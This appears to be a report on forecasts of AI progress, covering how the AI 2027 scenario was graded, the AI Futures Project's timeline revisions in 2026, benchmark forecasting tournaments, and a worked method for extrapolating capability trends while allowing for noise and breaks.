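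The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software fixes, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The average also depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category, which the authors preferred, gives 58–66%, while averaging individual predictions gives 75%.

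The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. They explain that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, so it was already below their prediction in the first month.

In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70–90%, depending on the method. This time it left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the miss on SWE-bench, so the new grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%. It also recorded two clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey showed no growth in public concern about AI.

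An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that at the end of September 2025 events were only about a month behind the scenario. A month's delay on events due five months after publication means progress at about 83% of the predicted pace, so this finding is closer to the authors' grade than it sounds. The reviewer also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. *AI 2027* differs from an ordinary extrapolation in the sharp acceleration it describes during 2027, which the grades for 2025 hardly test.

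### The AI Futures Project's dates in 2026

The group's forecasts concern three milestones that are easy to confuse:

- An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if the alternative were to keep all its human software engineers.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace a company's entire human research staff.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

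| Forecast | Automated Coder (median) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | – | All six forecasters: probably in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

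The January dates followed the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The change was largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Relying on judgement rather than the data behind the doubling time, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

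In August the group added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. These gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method, which made the forecasters more confident but barely moved their medians. The group also clarified that its dates now assumed development as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some earlier forecasts were ambiguous about this, so the clarification may explain a small part of any difference between the earlier and newer dates.

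Lifland and colleagues said METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason for the November change. A year earlier, the group had pushed its dates later because it expected AI to give little help before coding was fully automated, and the report undercut that expectation. In August, AI's contribution to research had been well behind the scenario, but by November the group put it five months ahead. Agents improved in between, but such a large swing in three months also shows that this contribution is hard to measure.

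None of these milestones has reached its forecast date. Anthropic's date is the earliest, as the company expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that forecast specific enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true. In October, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the core of model training, which also suggests the forecast is unlikely to come true.

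### Forecasts of a slowdown

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He opened with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns.

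He gave no date and named no benchmark, so most of the essay can't be judged right or wrong. His suggestion that returns might already be diminishing held up poorly in the short run. Less than four months later, the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from about 7% to 50%, and GPT-4 followed within a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss did stall for almost three years after GPT-4 before improving again.

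In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis predicted in March 2025 that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. This was right about pretraining, since OpenAI's pretraining losses show no gain over GPT-4.5 until 2026, but wrong about the finished product. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, while o3, a weaker model than GPT-5, scored 12 points above GPT-4.5.

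Ruthenis also thought that agents were no better at staying on course than in the days of GPT-3.5, and he expected rival views to become implausible by the end of 2025. But the longest time horizon METR measured rose from 94 minutes in April of that year to 289 minutes in November. He also expected reports of AI models innovating on their own to be misleading or cherry-picked, and AI results in mathematics in 2026 proved him wrong. He had written, however, that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might fail too.

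He was too optimistic about one benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025, but the best score at that point was 41%. His claim that reinforcement learning would not carry over to work that is hard to check remains open, though METR's results on tasks that call for judgement give it some support. His prediction that current methods would not lead to AGI is not due to be scored until the 2030s.

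In October 2025 FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, restated its "Not-So-Fast" view. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. It is too early to judge that forecast, because the predicted arrival is still years away. The logistic curve fitted to METR's data in early 2026 had a three-hour ceiling, which new models passed almost immediately.

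### Benchmark forecasts, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years. For June 2022, they predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Recognition of actions in video improved slightly faster than they expected, while resistance to deliberately misleading images improved more slowly.

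The forecasters badly underestimated how fast a score could rise, but the size and even the direction of their measured error depended on one paper's publication date. The MATH result appeared on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

Steinhardt then registered forecasts of his own. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the June 2023 MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU score was at the 66th. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt's published reasoning was less accurate than his numbers, because he had forgotten that larger models would train on more data and had not considered that the next model to set a record might use less specialised mathematical training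 than the last. With only two benchmarks, he could not tell how much of his success was luck.

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that have an answer so far. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened in AI:

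| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

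### The expert panel

The institute has since set up a standing panel that regularly answers new questions. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public gave their views on AI in science. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems in 25 years. OpenAI's proof on Navier–Stokes came about a year after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after that.

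Many of the lower forecasts relied on that base rate, or on the view that such problems need concepts beyond current models. Others relied on the prize's waiting period of at least two years, which delays the award but not the solution. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and were much less surprised than the median forecast suggests.

In spring 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, the panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

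The forecast of 3.4 hours matches a doubling time of seven months over the remaining eight months. Seven months was METR's long-run figure, but METR had already reported in January that horizons were growing faster. The growth rate METR measured for models since 2023 would have given almost 6 hours, and the rate since 2024 about 11. If METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the week-long tasks of November imply an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030.

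### Benchmarks and real-world effects

A common view is that forecasters underestimate AI on benchmarks and overestimate its effects on the world. A survey by the AI Digest at the end of 2024 tested both. Its 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and unusually concerned about AI, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

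| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
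| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, though they still tended to be low. The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey's starting figure for revenue was partly out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, and even threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

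Forecasts of AI's real-world effects erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated public concern. *AI 2027* was close on revenue but far too high on how much AI would help researchers in 2025.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the type of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports having expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimates about 20 times. On ordinary jobs inside AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. A single forecast of AI progress in software would have been far too low for easy-to-check tasks and somewhat too high for ordinary jobs.

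### Trends against judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than they were individually, but still no better than the formula. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which such a formula predicts well, so this result applies less directly to AI than to the tournament as a whole.

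Other evidence also favours extrapolating trends over relying on judgement, though. Cotra's projections of spending and prices held up, but the input she had adjusted by judgement did not. Many forecasters who underestimated progress on Cybench had reasoned that the test was hard and had not extended its past scores. METR's recent trend would have given the panel's experts a more accurate forecast than the trend implied by their median. But extrapolation would not have predicted the 2022 jump in MATH scores, because they had barely moved before then.

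The questions are not all independent tests. GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU, and a specially trained version of it set the record on MATH, so anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was wrong on both questions. The four AI questions in the tournament overlap in the same way. The results show that forecasters underestimated progress during a fast period, but not that they will always err in that direction. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from an earlier contest and found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress.

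Short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right on the longer-term questions. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups could see the same benchmark trends, but they disagreed about what those benchmarks would eventually mean.

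## How to use a trend in a forecast

Several of the failed forecasts gave less than a 10% chance to what happened, so their ranges were too narrow and their central estimates were too low. A forecaster can do better by working out how fast errors grow, what drives the trend, and how likely the trend is to break. The example below does this for an imaginary measure of AI ability. Its numbers are invented, except where the text names a source.

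### How fast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond started with yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so after a bad year the forecaster extends the trend from that year's cost and doesn't expect a return to the old trend line.

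For a forecast t years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is roughly

K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The t comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The t²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, since an error in the slope does more damage the further the line runs.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each past year, estimating the drift from the previous five changes and predicting the costs that followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for these runs matched the data well.

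The test is somewhat biased in favor of extrapolation. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out include nuclear power, which became more expensive, and a forecaster at the time could not have known to leave it out. But the errors include those from several sudden changes of trend, and the method still worked.

### Three years ahead

Suppose the measure has doubled twice a year on average, with yearly noise of half a doubling, and the record covers six yearly changes. Three years ahead, the median is six doublings, or 64 times today's value. The spread is:

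- variance: 0.5² × (3 + 3²/6) = 1.125
- standard deviation: √1.125 = 1.06 doublings, a factor of 2.09
- range within one standard deviation: 64/2.09 to 64 × 2.09, or about 31 to 133 times today's value

A third of the forecast's variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. That share rises to half when the forecast covers as many years as the record. Testing more models from the same six years would reduce measurement error, but it would not make the drift much more certain, because the drift estimate depends only on the first and last values and the time between them.

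Noise of half a doubling is plausible but may be too low. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. That is 2.0 doublings in one year and 2.7 in the next, which suggests noise of about half a doubling, though two years may be too few to estimate it from. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. Their two fitted curves suggest noise of 0.9 or 1.5 doublings for something that doubles twice a year, although none of the 53 technologies improved that fast. With noise of one doubling, the range becomes 15 to 278.

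Six changes are also too few to estimate the noise precisely. The simple calculation gives a 90% range of 19 to 215 times today's value. The range widens to roughly 10 to 405 times after allowing for uncertainty about the noise and for the tendency of good years to cluster.

A forecast of a distant date depends far more on the trend's slope than on its starting value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month was eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were twice as long, the forecast date would be seven months earlier, whereas halving the doubling time would make it 2.4 years earlier.

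### Replacing time with its causes

The calculation so far treats progress as a function of time. To estimate how a fall in spending would affect progress, a forecaster has to split the trend into its causes.

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year. Effective compute then doubles four times a year while the measure doubles twice, so each doubling of effective compute is worth half a doubling of the measure. Now let compute growth slow to twofold a year:

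| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 64 times |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 23 times |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 8 times |

In the second row, algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and in the third they slow down along with compute. This choice matters more than the assumed split. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. The 23 in the second row changes only to 16 or 26 at the ends of that range.

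Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the third row. In their model, the time horizon is a power of effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that themselves need compute. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too. Its growth rate settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of that compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, then

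growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. The researchers also tried a version in which human labour contributes to research and keeps growing at its old rate, and there the horizon's growth fell by about 45%.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The resulting forecast is that AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after spending growth slows.

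As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose roughly as a power law in training compute over four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, growing from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

Events since then are hard to reconcile with a constant c. METR's time horizon began growing faster in 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth, probably because of RL, and the model does not account for such a change in method. The model also assumes that AI systems will not do enough research to speed up progress without more chips. It still gives a reasonable estimate of what a slowdown in compute would do if nothing else changed. That estimate is better than the one in the second row of the table, which assumes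 that researchers can keep finding improvements at the old rate with far fewer experiments than they had expected to run.

### Adding the chance of a break

A random walk allows for good and bad years around one average pace, but not for a lasting change in that pace, and AI measures have shown such changes. Ho and colleagues found that their measure of capability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their test for an acceleration.

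*TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, found a break in the trend of its main score in December 2025. The score had doubled every 14 months before then and has doubled every three months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). *TasteVal* located the break by running a Chow test at every possible date. The test checks whether two lines, one fitted before the date and one after, fit the data much better than a single line.

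Downward breaks in a trend also have causes. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini compares AI with the US space programme. He recounts that NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then halved within five years and never recovered. Someone who extended the trend in 1965 would have expected people on Mars. The trend broke because progress had depended on a budget that could not keep growing, not because the engineering had reached a limit.

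The simplest way to include breaks is a weighted mixture. Give the current trend a 60% chance. Give 20% to a slowdown to one doubling a year, which is the third row of the table above. Give the last 20% to a speed-up to three doublings a year, which would happen if algorithmic progress became twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Each case keeps the same noise as before. The median is still 64, but the 80% range changes a great deal:

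| Assumption | 80% range after three years |
|---|---|
| No break | 25 to 164 times |
| 5% chance of each break, starting now | 21 to 200 times |
| 20% chance of each break, halfway through | 18 to 229 times |
| 20% chance of each break, starting now | 8 to 520 times |

If each break has a 20% chance of starting now, the ratio between the top and bottom of the range is ten times as large as with no break. Most of the uncertainty then comes from not knowing which trend applies, and very little from noise around it, so fitting past data more carefully would hardly narrow the forecast.

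The weights are a matter of judgement. The time-horizon data contain one break in seven years. If breaks come at random, the chance of another within three years would be about a third. The past break was upward, but the limits on spending and chips are a reason to expect a downward one.

Farmer and Lafond's larger errors already include some breaks in the trend. A forecaster who also models breaks with a mixture should therefore use the plain formula for the noise, as here, to avoid counting those breaks twice.

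### From a measure to an event

Most people want to know when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers, not when an index will reach 64 times its present value. A trend line doesn't show which value of the index corresponds to that ability, so forecasters have to estimate it separately. The AI Futures Project has worked on this step longer than most.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates an AI company year by year. Compute and staff produce better software, and software multiplied by training compute gives effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and later chooses more of the experiments, which speeds up research. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute passes a threshold. Running the simulation many times with different settings gives a range of dates.

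At first they set the threshold using METR's time horizons. They guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extended the trend to find the effective compute at which models would reach it. Kokotajlo was already uneasy about this in December 2025, and asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years if the horizon doubles every four months and about six years if it doubles every seven.

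The assumed shape of the trend was as much of a problem. The group expected each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and left his other settings alone, his forecast moved five years later, to 2034.

Naam found a 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal ones, which adds to the uncertainty. Even if both horizons grow at the same pace, one trails the other by five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

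In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the threshold. Its favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates as a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

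The required level matters much less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The present level matters more:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

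Neither study is reliable. METR thought its own result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff at an AI company probably overestimate their gains from AI. The growth rate is based on even less evidence, mainly two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, the earlier of which covered only 30 heavy users.

The other new anchor is revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Companies report revenue, so it is easier to check than uplift, but a forecaster still has to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first has an Automated Coder.

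The agreement between the AI Futures Project's three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were fully independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing trend lines in this way, provided they are independent. The three methods are only partly independent, because the same people chose the settings for all of them and they share one simulation of compute and research. The group also admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

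The final forecasts are a weighted mixture of the methods, adjusted by judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and evidence but reached different forecasts for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his range ran to 2070.

### Simple lines against large models

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR objects that so many parameters make it hard to understand and easy to overfit, and that changing just one, which controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. In this model, AI automates a growing share of research tasks,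 and people's work on the rest limits the pace. If AI can do half the tasks, effective research labour doubles. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its settings educated guesses. It is mainly useful as a check on the larger model, because it gives broadly similar results without the parameter he trusts least. He also points out that nobody can test either model's account of automation on the years before 2025, because AI did little of the research then.

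A straight line on a logarithmic chart needs only two parameters, and such lines have done well against expert judgement over a year or two. The case for using them is weaker over longer periods. In a post on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt extended a 170-day doubling time to one-month tasks at 80% reliability and got a date four years away. He put little trust in the answer, because compute growth would probably slow towards the end of that period and AI might be speeding up research by then. Extending the line assumes that these two effects cancel out. It also can't show what would happen if only one occurred, which governments and investors often want to know.

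A detailed model can mislead after an outcome to which it assigned a low probability. In November, Lifland and colleagues found that their simulations had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration implied by METR's report on Anthropic. They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the report. In those, the median date for an AI able to replace a company's researchers was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they also required a match with their estimate for May, the date moved later again. Filtering is correct if the model is right, but a result this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, and the surviving histories are the ones with the most extreme settings. The simpler extrapolations therefore deserve at least as much weight here.

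For the next year or two, a forecaster should start by extrapolating the trend, then widen the range to allow for a possible break in it. For longer forecasts, it is worth modeling the inputs that drive the trend, mainly to learn which assumptions the predicted date depends on.

### What should change the forecast

Carlini advises people who believe in a limit to say in advance what result would prove them wrong. The same advice applies to people who believe in a trend. For example, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would expect AI sooner if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it grew twofold or less. Anthropic's revenue had already grown fivefold by May. He also thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow down within a year or two, but so far they have sped up.

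The invented mixture shows how much a year of data should change a forecast. It starts with a 60% chance that the trend continues and a 20% chance of each break. If the measure doubles three times in the first year, the chance of the faster trend rises from 20% to 65%. If the measure doubles two and a half times, that chance rises only to 25%, because the old trend produces such a year fairly often.

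Measurement error weakens the evidence further. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies an error of about half a doubling. If the first and last measurements each have an independent error of that size, observing three doublings in a year raises the chance of the faster trend to 37% instead of 65%. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a single record-breaking model should move a forecast less now than it would have in 2024.

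In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. In November, week-long tasks put the result near the top of her original range, so her median was too low but her range was about wide enough.

A change in the estimated slope should usually move a forecast date more than a change in the threshold, as in the revisions that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours at the time, 12 doublings short of Kokotajlo's old threshold of three years of work. On a plain exponential, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 18 months, and then lowering the threshold to one year brings it forward by another six.

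Evidence about inputs mainly affects the later years of a forecast. If the large cloud companies cut their chip orders in 2027, a forecaster should leave the estimate for that year almost unchanged and lower the growth rate for 2028 and after, by up to half if compute growth halves. A careful new study of coding uplift could have a larger immediate effect. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a measured uplift of 1.2 would make the forecast date for the Automated Coder a year later, and an uplift of 4 would make it about eight months earlier.

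The same observation can also change two forecasts by different amounts. Davidson treats METR's report on Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Both forecasts depend on how much AI helps now and how fast that help is growing, but the second also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
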